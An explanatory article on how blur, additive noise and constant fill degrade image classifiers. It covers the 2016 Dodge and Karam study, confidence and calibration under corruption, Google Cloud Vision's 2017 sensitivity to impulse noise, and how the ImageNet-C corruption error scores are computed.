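# How blur, noise and constant fill change what image classifiers see

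## What a classifier outputs and what the three edits do to a picture

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "container ship". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. They are very accurate on clean photographs that resemble their training pictures, but often much less accurate on degraded ones. A slight blur, some random noise or a patch of flat colour can lower a classifier's confidence or change its answer, even when a person still recognises the object at once and nobody designed the change to cause a mistake.

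Engineers care about how blur and noise affect classifiers because cameras go out of focus and sensors produce noise in dim light. Researchers also want to know which properties of a picture decide a classifier's answer. They can't tell by reading its millions of weights, but they can investigate by degrading one property at a time. Here, an edit is any change someone makes to a picture without reference to the classifier. The three edits are blur, noise and constant fill, which replaces pixels with a single colour.

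### The photographs

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted by English nouns. An annual competition used a subset of it with 1,000 classes. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers often test on the validation set instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, does this in most of its experiments.

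Paid workers labelled the photographs by voting on whether each one contained a given object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Each photograph has only one label, though, even if it shows several things. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so a changed answer may be a small switch from one terrier to another or a large one from a dog to a ship.

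### From pixels to scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255 before rescaling. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. The network outputs 1,000 numbers, one score for each class.

A convolutional network computes its output by sliding small filters over the picture. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, explain that each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its inputs from a small neighbourhood, and all the units of one filter share the same weights. The layer therefore records how strongly each spot in the picture matches the filter's pattern. VGG-CNN-S, one of the networks Dodge and Karam tested, has 96 filters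 of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer. Pooling stages then keep only the largest response in each small window. This widens the area that feeds the units of the next layer, so responses depend on a few pixels in early layers but on much of the picture in late ones.

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design in which a 224 × 224-pixel picture with 16 × 16-pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for its position. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. One extra token, which belongs to no patch, collects the information that the final layer uses to produce the scores.

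A convolutional network has locality built in, while a transformer has to learn nearly all the spatial relations between patches. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far attention reaches, averaged over 5,000 images. Even the lowest transformer layers combined short-range attention with attention across the whole picture. In a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, the area that influences a unit began small and grew gradually through the layers. Large transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without a far larger private collection, did not learn short-range attention in their early layers and performed worse.

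*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) cautions that early claims of transformers' greater robustness to local damage often relied on comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. The models therefore differed in size and training data as well as architecture.

### Confidence and accuracy

The last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If z(k) is the score of class k, then

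p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(1000))]

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest p, and its confidence is the value of that p. Confidence can also refer to the p of a particular class, usually the correct one. The values of p depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

A classifier's confidence can differ from its chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network calibrated if, of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, they found that the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer ResNet was substantially higher than its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that training can still reduce the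 penalty it minimises by raising confidence after the network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that most models are slightly overconfident on familiar data and tend to become more so as the data become less like the training set. If blur lowers a confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of a correct answer may well have fallen further.

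Accuracy compares a classifier's answers with the labels and ignores its confidence. Top-1 error is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is not the labelled one. Top-5 error counts a mistake only when the label is missing from the five highest-scoring classes. Russakovsky and colleagues justify top-5 error with a photograph of a strawberry and an apple that is labelled only "strawberry", so an algorithm has no way to tell which of the two to name. The competition winners' top-5 error fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.25 per cent in 2017, against roughly 5 per cent for a trained human, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Top-1 error is the more direct measure for studying edits, since it registers any change that moves the correct class out of first place.

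### Blur, noise and constant fill

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour d pixels away has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ (sigma) is the width of the blur in pixels. With σ = 2, a pixel two steps away counts 61 per cent as much as the centre, and a pixel six steps away about 1 per cent. The averaging fades fine detail, such as fur and small lettering, more than broad shading. At σ = 2, smooth stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 29 per cent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 95 per cent. Dodge and Karam used σ from 1 to 9 and limited the average to a window of four times σ.

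The effect of a blur with a given σ depends on the size of the picture. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) reports stable performance up to σ = 0.4 and a rapid decline from 0.8 on microscope images of single cells, each 40 by 40 pixels. Relative to image width, a σ of 0.8 in these images is equivalent to about 4.5 in a 224-pixel photograph.

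Additive Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each colour value of each pixel. The numbers average zero, and their standard deviation, in grey levels out of 255, sets the strength of the noise. At a standard deviation of 50, about a third of all values move by more than 50 levels. The average brightness of a large area hardly changes, so big shapes stay visible under the added fine grain. Dodge and Karam tested standard deviations from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. Some reported noise levels are variances, which are the square of the standard deviation, so a variance of 50 is a standard deviation of only about 7.

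Constant fill replaces pixels with one colour, such as black, grey or an average colour. Over a whole picture it leaves nothing to classify, so whole-image experiments use it in diluted form:

new pixel = (1 − a) × old pixel + a × fill colour

At a = 0.5, every difference in brightness shrinks by half and the pattern stays intact, while at a = 1 only the fill is left. Dodge and Karam lowered contrast this way, by blending images with grey. The alternative is to fill one region completely, using a mask, which is a map of where the edit applies.

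### Losing confidence and changing the answer

This example uses invented scores for a classifier with three classes. Someone edits a photograph of a cat, first lightly and then more strongly.

| Picture | Scores: cat, fox, teapot | Confidences | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | cat |
| Light edit | 4, 3.5, 1 | 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 | cat |
| Stronger edit | 3.2, 3.5, 1 | 0.41, 0.55, 0.05 | fox |

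The light edit lowers the classifier's confidence in "cat" by almost a third but leaves top-1 error unchanged. The stronger edit lowers the cat's score by a further 0.8, less than the 1 that the light edit took off, but it causes a flip, a change of the highest-scoring class. This happens because the cat's lead over the fox goes from 2 to 0.5 to −0.3. Accuracy over many photographs can therefore hold steady under mild edits while confidence is already falling, then drop quickly once many leads pass zero. A flip does not always add an error. If the classifier had called the original a fox, a flip to "cat" would have corrected a mistake, and a flip to "teapot" would have left the error count unchanged.

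Confidence is the more sensitive measure and the harder one to compare between networks. Halving the original scores to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.67, although halving the scores never changes the order of the classes for any picture. Two networks that give identical answers can have scores that differ by such a factor, and so differ in confidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, left class probabilities out of their measure of flips because of differences in calibration.

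### Average case and worst case

Whoever blurs a photograph does not consult the classifier first. An adversarial perturbation is different: an attacker computes it from a particular classifier in order to make that classifier fail, and keeps it small, often too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who call their edits corruptions, put the contrast into two formulas. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer to picture x, y for the correct label, c for an edit from a collection C, and δ for a pattern added to the pixels:

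corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

P is the probability of a correct answer on a randomly drawn picture. The first formula averages P over edits, ideally weighting each edit by how often it occurs in the world. The second finds P for the most damaging pattern δ whose size ‖δ‖ is below a small limit b. It applies the same δ to every picture, but attackers commonly compute a new one for each, which lowers the worst-case probability further.

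If a classifier is right on 80 per cent of blurred photographs and 60 per cent of noisy ones, and both edits are equally common, its corruption robustness is 70 per cent. Its adversarial robustness could still be close to zero. A classifier can also have high adversarial robustness and low corruption robustness, because strong blur or noise changes the pixels far more than b allows. Dodge and Karam exclude adversarial noise because they consider such carefully chosen patterns unlikely to occur in practice. The average case is also useful for studying what networks have learned, because failures found without a search reflect how the network commonly responds to that kind of picture.

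### What a changed answer can mean

An edit can help show what a classifier relies on because it removes some properties of a picture and keeps others. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give the example of a robin classifier, whose answer should change only if the deleted part contained the robin. They simulated deletion with a constant colour, noise and blur. The same reasoning applies to edits of whole pictures. If blur removes the texture of the feathers but keeps the outline, and the answer changes, the answer may have depended on the texture. Dodge and Karam tentatively interpret their own blur results this way.

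The rival explanation is that the edited picture is unfamiliar. Training fitted the weights to ordinary photographs and did not determine what the network should output for a bird under heavy grain. On this account, the outline would have been enough in a sharp picture, but softened edges produce filter responses unlike those in training, and the later layers turn them into a wrong answer. Fong and Vedaldi noted that networks can give nonsensical outputs for images that almost never occur in normal use. They found that noise and constant fill trigger such artefacts more easily than blur does, because they create sharp colour contrasts. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines a particular problem with constant fill. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so something has to replace the deleted region, and the network may respond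 to the replacement.

Both explanations predict a drop, so other observations are needed to distinguish them. If the network depended on a property, different edits that remove it should do similar harm. If the cause is unfamiliarity, the harm should vary with how the edit looks, and the wrong answers may be things that resemble the edit. Retraining on edited pictures is not a decisive test, because recovered accuracy shows only that enough information was left in the picture, and the retrained network may use cues that the original never used. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the missing property was not necessary for that picture, though the network may still have used it alongside others.

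## The 2016 test of four networks on blurred and noisy photographs

Before 2016, researchers had tested classifiers on degraded handwritten digits and low-quality pictures of faces. Dodge and Karam ran what they describe as the first large-scale test on natural photographs. They showed four pretrained networks the same pictures at many levels of degradation and counted the correct answers. They did not train the networks further, so the results apply to networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

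The Caffe Reference network is a version of AlexNet, an influential early design, with five convolutional layers and 61 million weights. VGG-CNN-S also has five convolutional layers, but 102 million weights. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and 138 million weights. GoogLeNet, which applies filters of several sizes side by side, has 21 convolutional layers by Dodge and Karam's count but only 7 million weights.

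To save computing time, the test used only 10,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs, ten chosen at random from each class. It covered five edits, applied one at a time.

| Edit | Settings | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | σ from 1 to 9 pixels | Large loss even at moderate settings |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation from 10 to 100 grey levels | Large loss; average below 20 per cent at 90 |
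| Lower contrast | Blend with grey, from 0 to 1 | Small loss over much of the range |
| JPEG compression | Quality from 20 down to 2 | Loss mainly below quality 10 |
| JPEG2000 compression | PSNR from 40 down to 20 decibels | Loss mainly below 30 decibels |

All four networks showed this pattern, so the weakness was not specific to one design. VGG-16 performed best overall. Under noise, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the two shallower networks, and Dodge and Karam suggest that extra layers allow for more features that noise does not affect. The number of weights can't explain the advantage, since VGG-16 has about 20 times as many as GoogLeNet. But the test can't isolate the effect of depth, because it included only two deep networks and two shallow ones, which also differ in other ways.

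The table's rows do not cover equal amounts of damage, which can make compression look less harmful than it is next to noise. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error), so a lower value means a larger error. Accuracy under JPEG2000 compression began to fall at 30 decibels, where the typical error is about 8 grey levels. The mildest noise in the experiment had a standard deviation of 10, which gives about 28 decibels, so it changed the pixels more than that compression did.

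Dodge and Karam also say that people still easily recognise the pictures at a noise level of 90. They did not test people, though later studies did.

### The Persian cat and the weakest noise

The paper's example is a photograph of a Persian cat, which VGG-16 classifies correctly. The network labels it "toy poodle" after a blur of σ = 2 and "chow-chow", another dog breed, after Gaussian noise. JPEG compression and lower contrast don't change the label.

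The caption gives the noise as σ² = 50, a standard deviation of about 7 grey levels, which is below the weakest setting in the main experiment. Dodge and Karam may have meant a standard deviation of 50, in the middle of their range. The example shows that noise can change a network's answer, but it does not reliably show how much noise is needed.

*Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016), a parallel study, tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, after further training on photographs of 200 bird species. For some photographs, noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level noticeably changed the network's highest class score. These photographs tended to show low-contrast objects, and the network had classified the clean versions with high confidence. Scores for photographs with distinctive colour patterns were more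 stable.

Slight damage also reduced accuracy. Setting 4 per cent of pixel values to zero, a scattered form of black fill, cut accuracy by 20 per cent for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and by 10 per cent for VGG19. On a set of flower photographs, random changes in brightness with a standard deviation of 16 cut AlexNet's accuracy from 87.0 to 43.6 per cent.

Rodner and colleagues measured how often a network's answer changed, as well as how often it was wrong. Mirroring the bird photographs left AlexNet's accuracy unchanged at 62.56 per cent but changed 14 per cent of its answers, because as many answers became correct as became wrong. The same may have happened in any of these experiments where accuracy stayed stable.

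Later networks were also sensitive to blur. In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (2022), Swingler tested three later convolutional networks on 590 training photographs that one of them, ResNet50, had classified correctly. He applied each edit at 30 increasing levels and recorded where accuracy fell below 50 per cent. For blur, he repeatedly replaced each pixel with the average of the 5 × 5 square around it. ResNet50 fell below 50 per cent after four passes, EfficientNetB0 after two and InceptionV3 after five, which correspond roughly to Gaussian blurs of σ = 2.8, 2.0 and 3.2. InceptionV3 normally takes larger pictures, so its advantage over the other two is smaller than these figures suggest.

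Black rectangles, 2 to 5 pixels on a side, halved ResNet50's accuracy when they had changed 3 per cent of the pixels. Swingler had to darken the photographs from an average pixel value of 151 to 18 to do the same. As in the 2016 contrast test, weakening the whole pattern evenly did little harm compared with disturbing it locally. Swingler chose pictures that ResNet50 already classified correctly, so its accuracy could only fall, and the exact thresholds would differ on new photographs.

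### From the first layer to the last

Dodge and Karam compared how filters in VGG-16's first and last convolutional layers responded to the clean, blurred and noisy versions of the cat photograph, to find out where in the network the damage arises.

Blur changed the first layer's responses only slightly, but the last layer's responses differed considerably from those to the clean picture. Dodge and Karam conclude that the small early changes grew as they passed through the network. Noise had an immediate effect because many first-layer filters responded to the grain, which consists largely of fine detail. Later layers smoothed the grain away, but the last layer's responses were still very different from those that had led to "Persian cat" for the clean picture.

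The last layer's response had to change whenever the answer changed, because the layers that produce the scores take their input from it. The contrast in the first layer is informative, but it comes from a visual comparison of one photograph in one network. Dodge and Karam did not measure the size of the changes or check whether they were smaller for photographs the network still classified correctly.

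Dodge and Karam conjectured that blur lowers accuracy by removing textures. The experiment does not test this, because blur also changes other things, such as the sharpness of outlines. The compression results fit the conjecture only partly, because accuracy held up until the quality setting was very low, even though JPEG also discards fine detail. However, JPEG keeps the strongest fine detail in each small block, so enough texture may have survived. Later experiments tested the idea directly by giving pictures the shape of one class and the texture of another.

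### How the confidence scores move

Dodge and Karam also plotted the networks' confidence in the correct class for several photographs. It fell as quality decreased, for every network and every edit. These plots do not show how confident the networks were in their wrong answers, because confidence in the correct class falls whether the remaining probability goes to one wrong class or is spread over hundreds.

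Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, recorded the highest confidence for each picture, whichever class received it. They wanted an alarm to warn the operator of a camera system when its pictures no longer resembled the training data. They used confidence scores because a working system always produces them, whereas it has no correct labels to check against.

Their method first collects the confidences for a large set of normal pictures, here the 50,000 validation photographs. It then compares them with the confidences for a new batch, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. If F(z) is the share of normal pictures with confidence at or below z, and G(z) is the same share for the new batch, the test statistic is

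D = largest value of |F(z) − G(z)| over all z

The alarm goes off when D exceeds a limit that depends on the batch size. With 1,000 pictures and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.051, so a gap of slightly more than 5 percentage points anywhere between the two curves sets off the alarm.

Sun and Lampert applied each edit at every strength to all 100,000 ImageNet test photographs and ran five convolutional networks on the results. They used Gaussian blur from σ = 1 to 10 and Gaussian noise at levels from 5 to 100. They call the noise level a variance, but it is a standard deviation, because their formula multiplies standard normal random numbers by it.

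On clean photographs, most of the five networks gave a large share of their answers a confidence near 1. Even weak blur reduced this share in SqueezeNet, ResNet50 and VGG19, and the alarm detected blur reliably in all five networks. Weak noise had less effect. At a standard deviation of 5, the test could not detect it in VGG19 or in NASNetAlarge, the most accurate network, even with large batches. At 10, it was still almost undetectable in NASNetAlarge. Stronger noise reduced the share of answers with a confidence near 1 in every network.

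Halving the brightness of every pixel, which is the same as blending the image equally with black, shifted the confidences of every network except NASNetAlarge. Dodge and Karam found that lower contrast reduced accuracy slightly. Together, these results suggest that a network's confidence can fall well before many of its answers change.

Confidence sometimes rose, however. Sun and Lampert replaced a growing share of pixels with pure black or white at random. NASNetAlarge's confidence fell until 60 per cent of the pixels had changed, then rose. At 100 per cent, its confidence was higher than on clean pictures, and the network labelled every image "window screen". Fine black-and-white grain looks somewhat like wire mesh, so the noise itself had supplied evidence for that class.

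Mild edits can also produce confident mistakes. *AQuA* (Paul, Drolia and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a barely visible motion blur led ResNet-101 to a wrong answer with 41.6 per cent confidence, which is high for a choice among 1,000 classes. A rule that discards low-confidence answers could miss such an error. Software that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality was also little help, since for motion blur one such program's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.1 with the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

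### Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy

Sun and Lampert's experiment cannot show whether the drop in confidence matched the drop in accuracy, because it used no labels. The usual measure for that is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pictures in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

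Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 pictures with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. It labels the other 40 with an average confidence of 0.5 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the calibration error doesn't show this because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

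Calibration error can also be zero for a useless program, such as one that gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a confidence of 0.001. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the measured error also depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early study. It tested ResNet-50 on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities, taken from ImageNet-C, a collection of edited validation photographs. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity increased. Across the 80 combinations of corruption and severity, the median calibration error was 0.102, and a quarter had an error of 0.164 or more.

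Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by one number, chosen on clean pictures, before the softmax. It lowered the median error to 0.072, but helped less as the corruption became more severe. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked better, with a median error of 0.032. On a smaller collection of images, single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium and strong corruption, so size alone probably does not explain the advantage of averaging.

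*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer with three more recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on 19 corruptions at five severities. As in 2019, the older networks' calibration error grew steadily with severity. The newer networks had a larger calibration error on clean photographs because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, had 86.2 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094, against 81.8 per cent and 0.038 for Vision Transformer. The newer networks' calibration error fell as the corruption became more severe.

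Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks. The networks that improved did so because they had been underconfident on clean photographs, not because they lowered their confidence by the right amount. For example, if a hypothetical network is right on 86 per cent of clean photographs with an average confidence of 77 per cent, and corruption reduces these figures to 70 and 68, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 even though confidence has fallen less than accuracy.

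Correcting the underconfidence removes that protection. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but for EVA at severity 5 it left the error 0.034 higher than with no correction. Hekler and colleagues averaged these results over all the corruptions, so they do not show whether blur and noise affect calibration differently.

Two studies show how blur and noise affect systems that return a list of likely classes instead of a single answer. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set its confidence thresholds on clean ImageNet photographs. Under out-of-focus blur at severity 3, the list included the correct class for only half of the pictures and was empty for 26.8 per cent. A different rule adds classes until their combined confidence reaches a limit, which can make the lists very long. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety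 for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three models trained on pictures with captions, with the aim of including the correct class 90 per cent of the time. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the lists grew to between 146 and 271 classes on average, yet SigLIP's lists included the correct class only 53 per cent of the time.

Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings from artificial corruptions may not apply to real changes, such as a hospital's switch to a different scanner. The figures above are therefore better evidence about blur and noise than about how much to trust confidence scores in general.

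### Google's Cloud Vision service in 2017

These experiments used networks that researchers could download, whereas Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested a commercial service in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. Cloud Vision returned several labels with confidence scores for each picture, but the researchers had no access to the network, its training data or its full list of labels. They ran the test on the service's demonstration website on 7 April 2017.

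The researchers used impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise. At a noise density p, each colour value has a probability p/2 of becoming 0 and p/2 of becoming 255, and otherwise stays the same. They started at a density of 5 per cent and raised it in steps of 5 percentage points until none of the returned labels matched the original ones. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the average density needed was 14.25 per cent, and 35 per cent was enough for every picture.

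The formula treats red, green and blue separately, so the share of pixels altered is higher than the noise density. If the changes are independent, a density of 14.25 per cent alters at least one colour value in about 37 per cent of pixels. Hosseini and colleagues reported that the objects remained easy to recognise. The service labelled a teapot "biology" at 10 per cent noise and an airplane "bird" at 20 per cent. Hiding a face from the service's face detector took more noise, an average of 23.8 per cent over 40 pictures.

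The noise pattern was random, so the test is closer to the average case than to an adversarial perturbation, although the researchers call it an attack and chose the strength of the noise by watching the service's answers. They measured the noise density at which the service first failed on each picture, not its accuracy at a fixed density.

They then removed the noise with a filter that estimates damaged values from neighbouring pixels, and the service gave mostly the original labels. It had labelled a noisy photograph of a gazelle "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". After filtering, "mammal" and "gazelle" returned with their original scores of 92 and 91 per cent. The labels returned even though the filter could not recover the exact values that the noise had destroyed, so those values were not essential to them. Much of the harm therefore came from the black and white specks that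 the noise had added.

The result describes the service as it was in April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reported that the service had become more robust to altered pictures, although rotating a photograph could still change its labels.

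## Measuring 75 distortions on 50,000 images (ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P)

The early studies each used their own edits, strengths and pictures, so their results are hard to compare. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published two shared test sets to solve this. ImageNet-C contains distorted copies of the ImageNet validation photographs and is used to measure how often a classifier is wrong. ImageNet-P contains sequences of images with very small changes and is used to measure how often the classifier's answer changes.

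### Building ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, which are edits that a fixed algorithm applies to a whole picture.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles at a sensor, and impulse noise imitates bit errors. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, as frosted glass appears to do. Zoom blur averages copies of the picture at increasing magnifications. Where possible, the algorithm varies the corruption between pictures, for example by generating new fog for each one.

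Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 distortions. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (Orhan and Lake, 2019) gives the total as 15 × 5 × 50,000 = 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the main test. Gaussian blur, the blur that Dodge and Karam used in 2016, is one of these and doesn't count towards the main score.

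The machine-learning library YAMLE includes a version of the benchmark's code, with the setting for each severity. The table gives three of the five settings for Gaussian noise and defocus blur on full-size pictures.

| Severity | Noise, standard deviation on a 0–1 scale | The same in grey levels out of 255 | Defocus radius in pixels | Pixels averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 3 | 29 |
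| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 6 | 113 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 10 | 317 |

The noise covers most of the range that Dodge and Karam tested. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disk around it. Every pixel in the disk counts about equally, unlike in a Gaussian blur. A disk of radius 10 spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian blur with σ = 5.

The disk is a simplified model of a lens, so ImageNet-C's defocus results describe one idealised kind of defocus. According to *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023), the disk comes from geometric optics, which treats light as straight rays. The study also created blurs for other lens faults, such as coma, which smears a point of light into a comet shape.

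Different corruptions do different amounts of damage at the same severity level. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet's error is 56.5 per cent for brightness and 92.3 per cent for impulse noise. The damage also depends on the range of settings chosen. Lowering contrast did little harm over much of Dodge and Karam's range, but ImageNet-C's mildest contrast setting reduces every difference in brightness by 60 per cent, and its strongest by 95 per cent. AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption is 85.3 per cent, higher than on defocus blur.

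### The rule against training on the test

If a network was trained on the 15 corruptions, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new distortion. People cope with new distortions easily, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give new Instagram filters as an example. Their first draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 distortions.

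The 2019 version is less strict. It discourages such training, and researchers who do it should say so clearly. It also allows training on other distortions, including uniform noise, which differs from Gaussian noise only in the distribution of its random numbers. Researchers can therefore follow the rule and still train a network on something very close to one of the tests.

The draft also warns against using small images to estimate robustness on larger ones, because results on corrupted images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict it.

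### From five error rates to one score

Let E(s, c) be a network's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s. The Corruption Error compares the network with AlexNet:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

Here A(s, c) is AlexNet's error on the same pictures. The result is usually multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption. Lower scores are better. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values.

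Suppose a network's error rates under Gaussian noise at the five severities are 45, 56, 71, 87 and 96 per cent. These invented rates add up to 355, and AlexNet's real rates add up to 443 (five times its average of 88.6). The network's Corruption Error is therefore 355 / 443 = 0.80, or 80 per cent, which is the same as ResNet-50's published score for Gaussian noise.

mCE rewards a network for being accurate in general, because a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures will usually make fewer on damaged ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second measure, which counts only the increase in error:

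Relative CE(c) = sum over s of [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / sum over s of [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

The Relative mCE is the average of the Relative Corruption Errors over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9 per cent and AlexNet's is 43.5 per cent. With the rates from the example, the numerator is 355 − 5 × 23.9 = 235.5 and the denominator is 443 − 5 × 43.5 = 225.5. Their ratio gives a Relative Corruption Error of 104 per cent, which again matches ResNet-50's published value.

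### The 2019 results

More accurate networks generally had a lower mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet, with a clean error of 43.5 per cent, has an mCE of 100 by definition. VGG-19 had a clean error of 27.6 per cent and an mCE of 88.9, and ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9 per cent and an mCE of 76.7.

The next table gives ResNet-50's results for noise and blur. The average errors are approximate because they are ResNet-50's Corruption Errors multiplied by AlexNet's average errors.

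| Corruption | AlexNet, average error (%) | ResNet-50, average error (%) | ResNet-50, CE | ResNet-50, Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 73 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 77 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 61 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 73 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 64 | 80 | 110 |

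ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet in every row, but it still misclassifies most of the pictures. Its advantage is smallest on glass blur, and its error rises by less than AlexNet's only on defocus blur.

ResNet-50's Relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, even though its mCE is much better. Gaussian noise, for example, adds about 47 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and 45 to AlexNet's, but ResNet-50 stays well ahead because its error on clean pictures is almost 20 points lower. The gap between the two measures is larger for VGG-19, which has an mCE of 88.9 and a Relative mCE of 122.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy on clean pictures.

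That conclusion depends on measuring the loss by subtraction. AlexNet is right on only 56.5 per cent of clean photographs, so it can't lose more than 56.5 points, whereas ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. A program that always gave the same answer would lose nothing and have a perfect Relative mCE of zero. If we instead divide accuracy on distorted photographs by accuracy on clean ones, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust than AlexNet, at least against noise. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 keeps about 38 per cent of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps about 20 per cent.

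Some newer designs improved on both measures. DenseNet-121, in which layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers, has a higher clean error (25.6 per cent) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and Relative mCE (92.8), so greater accuracy on clean pictures can't explain the improvement. ResNeXt-101, a larger variant of ResNet, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a Relative mCE of 80.1.

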